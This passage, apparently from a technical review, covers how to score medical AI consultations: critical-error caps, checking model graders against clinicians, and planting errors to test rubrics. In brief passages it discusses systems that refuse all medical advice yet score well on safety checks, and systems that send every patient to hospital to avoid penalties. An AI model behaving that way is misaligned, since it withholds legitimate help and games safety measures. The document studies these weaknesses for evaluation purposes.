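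Evaluators who need a single number could test the cap before using it. They could show clinicians pairs of consultations, some dangerous and some merely poor, and ask which one they would rather a patient received. With a suitable cap, the scores would rank most pairs the same way the clinicians did. Until someone does this, evaluators should also publish the uncapped score so that readers can try a different cap.

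The rubric for the man with diabetes caps the total score at 45 after a clinician confirms the critical error. The capped score appears beside the original total and the critical-error flag, and systems are ranked by the flag first.

### Sending everyone to hospital

Caps strengthen the incentive to call an ambulance for everybody, and a ceiling on the whole system strengthens it most. Suppose a test has 20 emergencies and 80 minor complaints, and management counts for 20% of the total. Two systems both score 80 on everything except management:

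- **The alarmist system** sends every patient to hospital. It gets 100 for management in the emergencies and 0 in the minor cases, so its average total is 68.
- **The discerning system** gets 90 for management and a total of 82 in 99 cases, but it misses one emergency.

If the cap of 45 applies to the whole system, the alarmist system wins by 68 to 45. If it applies only to the case with the error, the discerning system wins by 81.6 to 68. Neither result is obviously right, because missing one emergency in 20 and sending 80 people to hospital unnecessarily are both serious failures. To judge between the systems, readers need to see both the rate of missed emergencies and the rate of unnecessary referrals.

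A system can also avoid a cap by giving no useful advice. To check their benchmark, Qiao and colleagues scored a set of generic refusals to give medical advice in 50 cases. The refusals passed 95% of the drug safety checks, compared with 91% for GPT-5.1, because a system that prescribes nothing is unlikely to fail them. They scored zero for history taking and diagnosis, so they would not have ranked highly overall, but a hospital that looked only at the safety figure would have preferred them to GPT-5.1. The key for the man with diabetes addresses this problem by counting a missing emergency instruction as a critical error.

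Kim and colleagues list both false reassurance and over-escalation as critical failures, so a system that avoids one by committing the other still has a critical failure. This discourages both extremes well, but it is too severe for most over-triage. Capping a consultation at 45 because the system sent Maria Lopez to hospital for gastritis would penalize the system as if it had left a patient with a heart attack at home. A management mark of 0 is a better penalty, and takes 20 points off the score in her case.

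## Checking the scores against clinicians

A cap is only as reliable as the grader that triggers it. If a model grader marks Consultation A as advising a dangerous delay, the evaluator needs to know how often clinicians reading the same transcript would agree. Clinicians also disagree with one another, so the evaluator has to measure how often they do.

### How the check works

The evaluator starts with a sample of responses. Buckley and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 from a handful of cases, written by weaker and stronger systems and, where relevant, by people. If all the responses came from one excellent system, nearly every mark would be high, and a grader that gave every response full marks would look accurate.

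At least two clinicians then grade each consultation with the same rubric and key as the model grader. They work separately, without knowing which system produced the consultation or what marks the other clinicians and the model grader gave. The evaluator measures how well the clinicians' marks agree before asking them to settle their disputes, by discussion or with the help of a third clinician. The evaluator then checks the model grader's marks against the settled ones. The original marks should be kept as well, because the settled marks don't show how much the clinicians disagreed.

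Qiao and colleagues followed most of these steps for MedConsultBench. For each of seven measures that depend on a model grader, they drew 200 items at random from different specialties and from both apparent successes and apparent failures. Two board-certified clinicians graded every item independently, and a senior clinician settled the larger disagreements. For the safety checker, which looks for dangerous drugs and doses, kappa was 0.88 between the two clinicians and 0.82 between the model and the clinicians' final grades. Agreement was lowest on whether a system had involved the patient in decisions, at 0.77 between the clinicians and 0.69 between the model and the final grades. Qiao and colleagues do not say whether the clinicians knew which system they were grading or how the model had graded it.

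Comparing the model's marks with the settled marks, but the clinicians' marks with each other, favours the model. Suppose each clinician is right on 90% of yes-or-no items and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with each other on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that is also right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will agree with either clinician on 82% of items, but with settled marks that are all correct on 90%. Evaluators usually treat the agreement between clinicians as a ceiling for the model, so this model would seem better than the clinicians although it is only as accurate as they are. Comparing the model with each clinician's original marks avoids this.

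Despite that advantage, the model fell short of the clinicians on all seven of Qiao and colleagues' measures, by 0.06 to 0.11. The safety checker came closest.

The evaluator should also run the model grader twice on the same transcripts to check whether it scores them consistently. When Qiao and colleagues did this on 50 cases, the two sets of safety results had a correlation of 0.92. A consistent grader can still make the same mistakes every time, so a high correlation doesn't show that its scores are correct.

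### Why 98% agreement can be poor

Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 consultations, and each flags 20 for a critical error:

| | Second clinician flags it | Second clinician does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First clinician flags it** | 10 | 10 |
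| **First clinician does not** | 10 | 970 |

The two raters agree on 980 of 1,000 consultations, or 98%. But when one flags a consultation, the other flags it only half the time. A third rater who never flagged anything would also agree with each of them 98% of the time.

Kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

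If both clinicians flagged 2% of consultations at random, they would both flag 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02) and both clear 96.04% (0.98 × 0.98). Chance agreement is therefore 96.08%, and kappa is:

(0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

The rater who never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common the errors are in the sample. Suppose a safety checker correctly judges 91% of unsafe plans and 91% of safe ones. If half the plans in the sample are unsafe, its kappa against a perfect reference is 0.82. If only 2% are unsafe, its kappa is 0.26, because most of the plans it flags are safe. Qiao and colleagues deliberately included failures in their sample, so their kappa of 0.82 might not hold for a system that rarely proposes an unsafe plan.

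For critical errors, an evaluator should therefore publish two simpler figures alongside kappa: the share of real errors the grader catches and the share of sound consultations it clears. Readers can then work out how many false alarms to expect at any error rate.

### Matching the statistic to the score

Different kinds of score need different measures of agreement:

| What the rater gives | Suitable statistic | Main weakness |
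|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for a criterion | Kappa | Changes with how common each answer is |
| A level from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Looks better when quality varies widely |
| A total out of 100 | Intraclass correlation | Looks better when quality varies widely |
| An order of systems or responses | Rank correlation | Ignores marks that are all too high or too low |

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. If one clinician gives Consultation B a 3 for stated confidence and another gives it a 4, that counts the same as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. The usual version squares the gap, so a difference of one level counts as 1 and a difference of four levels counts as 16.

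The intraclass correlation suits total scores. It compares how much the scores vary between consultations with how much they vary between raters. Suppose one clinician gives three consultations 60, 70 and 80, and another gives them 70, 80 and 90. The version of the statistic that measures absolute agreement gives 0.67, while the version that measures only consistency gives the maximum of 1 because it excludes the constant 10-point gap. Authors should state which version they used, because a constant gap doesn't affect a ranking but can move a consultation across a pass mark.

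A rank correlation measures whether two raters put things in the same order. Kendall's tau, in its simplest form, looks at every possible pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The two clinicians in the last example get a tau of 1, since they put all three consultations in the same order.

### Agreement on single criteria

Model graders have done best on narrow questions with clear answers. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a grader for an AI system that answers patients' questions about their operations. The grader sorted the answers into four categories and agreed with the physicians' reference 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

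The HealthBench team reported that its grader, GPT-4.1, was equivalent to physicians on all 34 criteria they evaluated, according to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026). Those criteria are specific, and the grader marks each one as met or not met.

Williams and colleagues got much worse results in Rwanda with broader criteria. They used 524 questions that community health workers had written to simulate requests for advice. Each had six answers, five from language models and one from a local clinician. Six doctors from a district hospital rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as logical reasoning, likelihood of harm and understanding of local context. Two of them rated each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Five model graders received the same rubric and four examples of human scores.

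A model grader counted as equivalent on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the doctors'. The results for English answers were:

| Model grader | Criteria on which it matched the doctors |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 of 11 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 |

The paper's discussion section gives GPT-5 one criterion instead of two. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on eight.

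Even a match on this test is weak evidence, because the test compares average scores. A grader could have the right average for "likelihood of harm" while giving high marks to the wrong answers. Williams and colleagues compared individual ratings and found an average weighted kappa of only 0.22 between a model and a doctor, compared with 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two models.

The doctors' low kappa is surprising, because discussion had already brought their scores within one point of each other. It suggests that most scores were similar, since kappa can be low despite close agreement when scores vary little. Williams and colleagues did not record how the discussion changed the scores, so we can't tell how much the doctors disagreed at first.

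The model graders failed most clearly on demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment based on characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity or income. They gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the doctors found problems in some. Combining the graders didn't help here because they all missed the same problems. The best combination matched the doctors on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. Williams and colleagues chose the combination's weights to fit the doctors' scores, so the gain might not carry over to new answers.

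Several graders also favoured longer answers. For each standard step up in length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 3.38 when Gemini graded, 2.57 when Claude did and 1.20 when the doctors did. A long consultation like A could therefore score higher even if the extra words don't help the patient. The doctors strongly favoured answers written by other clinicians, which could be a bias or could reflect quality that the models missed.

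Williams and colleagues suggest that rubric design is a likely reason their results differ from HealthBench's. This fits the Google team's finding that raters agree more on narrow yes-or-no items. But the two studies also used different graders, doctors and tests of equivalence, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the rubric. The graders in the Rwandan study have since been superseded, and newer ones may do better. But the study had its graders rate single answers, which are easier to follow than a consultation, where a fact in an early message can change the meaning of a later one.

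### Agreement on total scores

A grader can be right about most criteria and still give totals that are consistently too high or too low. The broadest evidence on this comes from Buckley and colleagues, who collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given in seven studies and had language models grade the same responses. The table shows how often each grader's score differed from the physicians' by no more than one point on the Bond scale, or by no more than 10% of the maximum score on the other scales. Weighted kappa is in brackets.

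| Task | Two physicians | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases (Bond score) | 92% (0.68) | 87% (0.65) | 83% (0.62) | 74% (0.56) |
| Emergency patients (Bond score) | 88% (0.66) | 87% (0.72) | 86% (0.73) | 91% (0.77) |
| Diagnostic reasoning (19 points) | 67% (0.92) | 30% (0.54) | 68% (0.80) | 28% (0.48) |
| Management decisions | 95% (0.90) | 71% (0.86) | 80% (0.88) | 84% (0.88) |
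| Written reasoning (R-IDEA) | 77% (0.83) | 75% (0.58) | 78% (0.71) | 82% (0.81) |

No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude was the best of the three on management and among the worst on diagnostic reasoning, so a good result on one task is not a reason to trust a grader on another. Buckley and colleagues advise evaluators not to rely on validation done on someone else's task.

Measured agreement depends on the statistic used. On the diagnostic reasoning task, the physicians had their lowest raw agreement, 67%, but their highest kappa, 0.92. A two-point difference on the 19-point scale fails the 10% test, but it is small compared with the gap between a good response and a bad one. Gemini matched the physicians on raw agreement, at 68%, but had a lower kappa, 0.80.

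The one-point allowance on the Bond scale is also generous. A grader that turned every 5 into a 4 would count as agreeing with the physicians every time, even though its scores would mean that the system never found the correct diagnosis.

Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. The trained model, PrecepTron, came close to the physicians' scores 4 to 15 percentage points more often than the original. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead was less reliable, and it lowered agreement with physicians on R-IDEA from 76% to 67%.

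On R-IDEA, the training also needed extra copies of examples with rarer scores. Without them, PrecepTron's raw agreement barely changed, but its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because it gave the most common scores more often. The extra copies made little difference on the other four tasks.

A grader trained this way also reproduces the scoring habits of the physicians who supplied the scores. If they scored long lists of diagnoses too generously, PrecepTron will score them too generously as well. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a hospital could retrain the grader on its own doctors' scores.

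### Agreement on rankings

An evaluator who only wants to know which system is better may not need accurate totals, because a grader that scores every system 10 points too low leaves their order unchanged. PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies, such as the order in which chatbots and doctors scored on R-IDEA. This is good evidence that a calibrated grader can recover comparisons between groups. It doesn't confirm that the original physicians' scores were right, because PrecepTron had learned to score as they did.

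Ranking individual responses is harder. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, using software that listens to appointments and updates the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote two rubrics for each of 823 cases, and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. A model grader then applied all three rubrics to ten notes from each of seven versions of the software.

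No clinician graded those notes directly. Shah and colleagues use "clinician agreement" to mean how similarly the model ranked the notes when using two clinicians' rubrics. For the first four versions, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and o3's. For the last three, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and o3's.

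Ten notes make 45 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics rank about 32 pairs in the same order and 13 in the opposite order. This agreement is well above chance but too low to settle which of two similar notes is better.

Shah and colleagues give two reasons for the change in the later versions. First, the notes had improved. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, which left less difference between notes to rank. Second, they say o3's rubrics had become better at ranking. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics apparently did not change between versions.

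The clinicians wrote their rubrics after comparing several notes from the software, which a key written in advance is supposed to prevent. Another possible explanation is that their criteria targeted faults that later versions no longer had. If so, the clinicians' rubrics would have become less useful for ranking the new notes, and o3's rubrics would have caught up without improving.

Shah and colleagues accepted a clinician's rubric only if the model grader always scored the clinician's favourite note above the worst one when using it. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The accepted rubrics separated the best and worst notes by a median of 83 percentage points, but this figure depends partly on the rule, which had already removed every rubric that failed to separate them.

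The main argument for machine-written rubrics is cost. A clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes and cost $29.50, while o3's cost about two cents. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, funded the study and employs several of its authors. The rubrics measured only how faithfully a note recorded the appointment, so a note that perfectly recorded Consultation A, including the advice to take an antacid and wait, could get full marks.

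### Agreement on critical errors

There is least evidence on how well graders detect the critical errors that trigger a cap. Qiao and colleagues' result for the safety checker is the most relevant, but it covers rules about drugs, which a program can look up. To recognise that "see your doctor next week" is dangerous for the man with diabetes, a grader must connect the advice with his symptoms. High agreement on ordinary criteria does not show that a grader can do this, since critical errors make up only a tiny share of all the marks.

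Graders can report similar error rates without flagging the same patients, so an evaluator has to check whether they did. The two clinicians in the kappa example both reported a rate of 2% but disagreed about half the consultations they flagged. In the chest-pain benchmark EDBench-CP, a physician and two versions of the model grader reported nearly the same rate of dangerous misses, but that alone doesn't show that they flagged the same patients.

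A random sample contains too few critical errors to test a grader well. If 2% of consultations have one, a sample of 200 will include about four. Even with 20 errors, a grader that caught 18 would have a catch rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. The evaluator can find more errors by searching consultations with low safety marks or alarms from any of several graders, but must also include a random sample of unflagged consultations to find errors that every grader missed.

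Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, consider omissions the hardest errors for model graders to catch. A grader can compare a statement with the source, but finding an omission requires knowing what should be there. Their example is a patient who once received bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs permanently sensitive to high levels of oxygen. A risk assessment before surgery could be accurate in every sentence and still endanger the patient by leaving out the bleomycin treatment.

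A case key makes omissions easier to catch. The grader answers a yes-or-no question about the transcript, such as "Did the system tell the patient to get emergency care now?", and doesn't have to work out that the instruction was necessary. The key helps only with omissions that its author thought of, and no measure of agreement can reveal an error that the criteria don't cover.

Clegg and colleagues also propose sending a judgment to a human whenever several model graders disagree. This is a sensible use of a clinician's time, but it depends on the graders making different mistakes. In Rwanda, the model graders agreed with one another more than with the doctors, and their near-unanimous verdict on demographic bias would not have triggered a review. A human therefore also needs to read some of the verdicts the graders agree on.

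### When clinicians disagree

Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) show how much trained clinicians' ratings can differ in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. OMNI has ten domains, including accuracy, safety, empathy and recognition of uncertainty. For each domain, raters choose one of four levels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark it as not applicable. Fifteen doctors and pharmacists used OMNI on 250 items, among them answers to health questions on Reddit, medical images and videos, and letters between doctors.

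Two raters gave exactly the same mark 30.8% to 53.4% of the time across the four kinds of task. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two levels of agreement and the two levels of disagreement, this rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They conclude that much of the variation was in the strength of the rating, not its direction. That is a fair conclusion, although merging levels also makes raters more likely to agree by chance. On the kind of task with the least agreement, two clinicians still differed about four times in ten on whether a response was good, bad or outside the scope of the question.

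The paper also reports Gwet's AC2, which ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. AC2 corrects for chance agreement but is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided ratings. It is a reasonable choice when most responses are good, but it would be a poor one for critical errors, because its yes-or-no version gives 0.98 for the two clinicians who shared only 10 of their 20 flags.

Part of the problem may be that the raters had no case key. Under OMNI, raters have to imagine an expert answer before they score each response. Only 3 of the 15 said they were very confident in doing this, and 8 said they were somewhat confident. Two clinicians who imagine different answers can give different marks even if they read the response the same way.

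Clinicians using a key can still disagree, and the remedy depends on the reason:

- **The rubric is vague.** One clinician gives Consultation B a 4 for stated confidence because "this could be a heart attack" implies that tests are needed. Another gives it a 3 because the system never mentioned tests. A clearer anchor would settle this.
- **The case is open.** One clinician assumes that the man can safely take aspirin, and another worries that he may be allergic. The case author can add the missing fact to his file.
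- **The clinicians have different values.** Both know that Maria Lopez probably has gastritis. One would accept a needless night in hospital to rule out a bleeding ulcer, and the other would not. Rewriting the rubric won't make them agree.

An evaluator can often find out why clinicians gave different marks by asking each one to quote the words they based their mark on and state any assumptions. If the quotations and assumptions match and the rubric's anchor is clear, the disagreement is probably about values.

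*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes 81.8% of the variation in disagreement to the individual case, and little to the criterion or the physician. Replacing a few harsh raters or badly worded criteria would therefore have done little to reduce disagreement. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because doctors can agree that a question has no firm answer and score a cautious reply with that in mind.

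Filling gaps in the case is therefore the most promising remedy, but its effect would be small, because missing information explained only 3.4% of the variation. Most of the rest remains unexplained. Physicians also disagreed most about replies of middling quality, so a validation sample of only excellent and terrible consultations would overstate agreement. This is another reason to include mediocre ones.

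When clinicians disagree about values, the evaluator has to decide how to score the answer. For an ordinary criterion, the evaluator can average the marks or give partial credit for a minority view, as the script concordance test does. For a critical error, the evaluator has to decide before grading whether one clinician's objection is enough or all of them must agree, as in NOHARM. Publishing the result under both rules would show readers whether the choice affects the ranking.

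Low agreement between clinicians also limits what an evaluator can conclude about the model grader. If two clinicians have a kappa of 0.32, a model that reaches 0.32 with them has matched a poor standard. Williams and colleagues suggest that a model may also disagree with clinicians because it is right and they are wrong. Measuring agreement can't show who is right, so an evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel.

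### Do the scores predict what happens to patients?

None of these validation studies tested whether patients do better after higher-scoring consultations. Qiao and colleagues say that outcome data informed their weights but do not report the correlations they used. Until someone publishes evidence linking scores to patient outcomes, a rubric score measures what clinicians approve of.

Laboratory results are one source of outside evidence. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) compares health workers' care plans before and after help from a language model. Doctors who saw the same patients rated the plans without knowing which was which. The study also checks decisions about tests and treatment against laboratory results for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, which makes it possible to see whether the plans doctors prefer also fit the results. These tests can help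 establish whether a patient had a condition such as malaria, but they don't measure whether the advice helped the patient recover.

Following patients after the visit is a more direct check. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for another study in Rwanda, panels of three doctors judge whether a patient needed a referral, first from the transcript of the visit alone and then with information about how the patient was doing 5 or 14 days later. With both judgments, researchers can tell whether a decision was reasonable at the time, regardless of how the patient did afterward.

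Even a good rubric's scores may correlate only weakly with patient outcomes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 consultations contain a critical error, and that serious harm follows 10% of those but only 1% of the others. About 2 patients come to harm after a critical error and about 10 after consultations without one, because illness sometimes gets worse despite good advice. The errors make harm ten times as likely, yet the correlation between error and harm is only about 0.12. With about two harmed patients in the error group, a study of this size could easily miss the effect. Researchers would need to follow many thousands of patients, or concentrate on emergencies, where bad advice does harm more often and more quickly.

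## Planting errors to see whether the rubric notices

Evaluators can test a rubric with a known error much sooner than they can follow thousands of patients. They change one detail in a response to introduce the error, then grade both versions with the same rubric. A lower score for the altered version means the rubric and its grader detected the error. If the scores match, a system could make that mistake without losing a point.

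If an evaluator changes the advice in Consultation B from emergency care now to a doctor's visit tomorrow morning, the response fails the required action and contains a critical error, so the cap applies. But if the evaluator leaves that advice alone and adds "Take a double dose of your diabetes medicine before you leave," every yes-or-no mark stays the same, because nothing in the key covers the addition. The extra dose could make the man's blood sugar dangerously low on the way to hospital.

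Whoever plants the error should not see the rubric. Chen, Maiga and colleagues built a system that writes rubrics from medical sources, and they tested it with errors written to contradict the rubric. Such a test shows whether a grader applies the criteria, but it can't reveal a danger that the criteria leave out.

### Making the altered replies

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in OpenAI o3's replies to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. They did this without reference to the rubric criteria, using 13 types of error that they drew from published failures of medical AI and revised with clinicians.

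For each reply, two models selected the types of error that could plausibly fit, and only types both had selected were eligible. A wrong dose, for instance, fits only a reply that mentions a dose. Another model then inserted an error and left the rest of the reply unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and a further model checked that the reply still read fluently and contained one error of the intended type that could affect the patient's care. An edit that failed was retried once. The process produced 6,344 pairs of original and altered replies.

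Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two reviewers looked at each pair, with the edit highlighted, and judged whether the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they said it could. "Could" is a fairly low bar, but some edits were plainly dangerous. One replaced ibuprofen with aspirin in advice about a child's ear infection. In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness.

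The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, an unsupported extra diagnosis and over-triage. In one pair, the edit attached an invented study to a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought the patient might consent to surgery because of it. On the other nine types, the reviewers agreed 84% of the time.

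### Wins, ties and losses

A pair counts as a win if the original reply scores higher, a tie if the scores are equal, and a loss if the altered reply scores higher. Paired AUROC combines the three:

paired AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

If 100 pairs produce 35 wins, 50 ties and 15 losses, the result is (35 + 25) ÷ 100 = 0.60. A perfect rubric would get 1, and a rubric that always gave both versions the same score would get 0.5, as would random guessing.

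A report should give the wins, ties and losses alongside the overall score, because different results can produce the same score. With a tie counted as half a win, 20 wins and 80 ties give 0.60, and so do 60 wins and 40 losses. The first rubric misses most of the planted errors but never prefers the reply with the error, while the second prefers that reply in 40 of 100 comparisons.

| Benchmark | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
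|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates how often the rubrics catch planted errors. When Farrow and colleagues regraded the same HealthBench pairs on another day, with the same grader and settings, 13% of them changed category. Many of the losses, where the reply with the planted error scored higher, are probably noise of this kind, since adding a medical error should rarely improve a reply. If noise raises and lowers scores equally often, it also accounts for about 11 of the 31 percentage points of wins, which means the scores registered about 20% of the planted errors.

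### Why most scores stay the same

A score changes only if the grader changes its verdict on at least one criterion, so an error that no criterion covers usually leaves the score unchanged. Farrow and colleagues had three models label which of each HealthBench question's criteria concerned the content that the edit had changed. Only 8% of the criteria did, and 66% of the altered replies had no such criterion.

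The next table compares the clinicians' reviews with the HealthBench scores. Each figure from the clinicians comes from only 18 reviews.

| Planted error | Clinicians: could change care | Original scored higher | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 24% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 60.5% | 45% |
| Drug that is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 56.7% | 47% |
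| Over-triage | 72% | 46.6% | 47% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 94% | 33.6% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 41% |
| Finding stretched to the wrong patients | 67% | 20.3% | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19.0% | 80% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 17.8% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 88% |
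| Failure to ask for information | 56% | 0% (6 pairs) | 33% |

The clinicians judged that every wrong dose and wrong threshold they reviewed could change care, yet the original reply scored higher than the one with the planted error in fewer than one in five of those pairs. A physician writing criteria for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good reply will mention emergency care, but not every number a reply might contain, such as the potassium level at which it tells a patient to go to hospital.

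A relevant criterion doesn't always help either. Individually, the relevant criteria had a paired AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for generic criteria shared by many questions. Part of the reason may be that the labelling counted a criterion as relevant to a wrong dose if it mentioned the drug. A reply that recommends a hundred times the safe dose still meets the criterion "recommends paracetamol", which would have to state the dose to detect the error.

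HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench, which helps explain its high rate of ties. But adding criteria is not enough to make a rubric catch errors reliably. In HealthBench, the original won 88% of the pairs that were not ties on questions with the fewest criteria, but 68% on questions with the most. With more criteria, the grader had more chances to score the two versions differently, often on points unrelated to the error.

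In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubrics work better when they list specific facts. They took 490 research questions from MedHallu, a set that pairs each correct answer with a convincing wrong one, and graded the answers with different kinds of rubrics. On the hardest pairs, a general rubric with items such as "medically accurate" had a paired AUROC of 0.40 when the small model Qwen3-14B was the grader, which is worse than guessing, and 0.64 with GPT-4.1. Rubrics that listed facts specific to each question raised these results to 0.74 and 0.79, so the weaker grader gained more. Removing the factual criteria lowered GPT-4.1's result from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%.

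MedHallu is an easy setting for such rubrics because the model that wrote them had seen most of the research abstract behind the correct answer, whereas someone writing a rubric for a new patient has no such abstract. A simple program that checked whether the text the model had seen supported each answer did nearly as well as the rubrics.

Changing the grader helped only a little. On another set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM 5.2 produced the fewest ties but also the most losses (17.2%).

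### What a cap can act on

A cap applies only to errors listed in the key. If Consultation B told the man with diabetes to double his medicine, which the key doesn't list as an error, it would keep its full 70 points and carry no safety flag.

Under-triage is the main danger in his case, and HealthBench's rubrics detected it better than any other planted error. But the original response scored higher than the under-triaged version in only 35.9% of pairs on LiveMedBench and 10.2% on HealthBench Professional. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a rubric covers even an obvious emergency, and should plant an under-triage error first.

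No key will cover every error, so graders should also report dangerous advice that it doesn't mention. A clinician can then decide whether to add that advice to the key and regrade every affected response, so that the cap still follows a written rule.

Planting errors also makes it easier to measure how well a grader catches the errors that the key does name. A random sample contains few critical errors, but an evaluator can plant 100. If the grader catches 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 82% to 95%, less than half as wide as it would be with 20 errors. The unaltered versions show how often the grader raises false alarms, provided a clinician has checked that those versions are sound.

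### Adding criteria for known errors

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they turned each of their 13 types of error into a penalty criterion and had GPT-4.1 apply the criteria to the HealthBench replies. It caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the over-triage and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omissions.

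The 90.6% is much less impressive than it looks. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 altered replies with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still called 29 of them fabricated. It also called 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024 fabricated. It apparently tends to flag citations whether or not they are real, so a system that cited good evidence would lose points.

The grader rarely penalised the original replies on 12 of the 13 criteria. The exception was failure to seek information, which it marked against about 45% of the originals. Whether a reply should have asked for more depends on the patient, and a general criterion doesn't give the grader a list of essential questions.

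The criterion for under-triage caught 43.6% of those errors, while HealthBench's own rubrics gave the original a higher score in 72.8% of the same pairs. The two measures differ, and noise inflates the second, but the gap suggests that a specific criterion such as "tells him to call an ambulance" works better than a general one about advice to wait.

### Checking claims against outside evidence

The other remedy used GPT-4.1 to split each reply into about 32 claims, search the web for each one, and judge whether the results supported it. Farrow and colleagues applied this to 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. They left out omissions because a missing sentence contains no claim to check.

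The planted error appeared among the extracted claims in 88.7% of the altered replies, and the checker marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those. The two steps together therefore caught about 78% of the errors that had not changed the rubric score. But the checker also flagged the corresponding claims in 55.3% of the original replies.

Some of those flags may be correct, because nobody had verified the originals. Even so, a checker that flags more than half of ordinary replies shouldn't be allowed to trigger a cap. The checker was also more useful for some types of error than others. It flagged every invented study, compared with 54% of the matching originals. For under-triage, it flagged 20 of 29 altered replies and 18 of the 29 originals, almost no difference. A checker can use web pages to confirm that a study exists more easily than to settle how urgently a patient needs care.

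Such a checker would be useful for sending doubtful doses, thresholds and citations to a clinician. A more reliable medical library might reduce the false alarms. The researchers considered MedScore, a more thorough method, but it produced about 170 claims per reply and they did not have the resources to check them all.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The 31.1% is not an estimate of how often rubrics catch the mistakes AI systems actually make. Farrow and colleagues planted one small error in an otherwise unchanged reply, while a real misunderstanding may affect several parts of a reply and make it lose points under several criteria. The mix of error types they selected also doesn't reflect how often systems make each one. About 23% of the HealthBench pairs contained invented evidence, which the rubrics almost never covered.

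Another weakness is that the originals were unverified. If o3's reply already failed the criterion about emergency care, weakening its advice further could not lower the score. So some ties may come from the original reply rather than a gap in the rubric.

Errors were easier to catch in replies by OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model, than in replies by o3 (paired AUROC of 0.664 against 0.608). OpenBioLLM-70B's replies were less than half as long as o3's, which explained part of the difference. Evaluators should therefore plant errors in replies from the kind of system they mean to test.

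The largest gap for consultations is that HealthBench supplied only six pairs in which the reply failed to ask for information. Planting that error in a full conversation is also harder than changing a dose. An evaluator who removed the question about sweating from Consultation B would have to delete the man's answer and rewrite any later advice that relied on it.

The method is still cheap enough for most evaluators to try. Farrow and colleagues spent $1,136 on commercial models for their experiments on the three benchmarks, mostly for grading.

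### When developers train on the score

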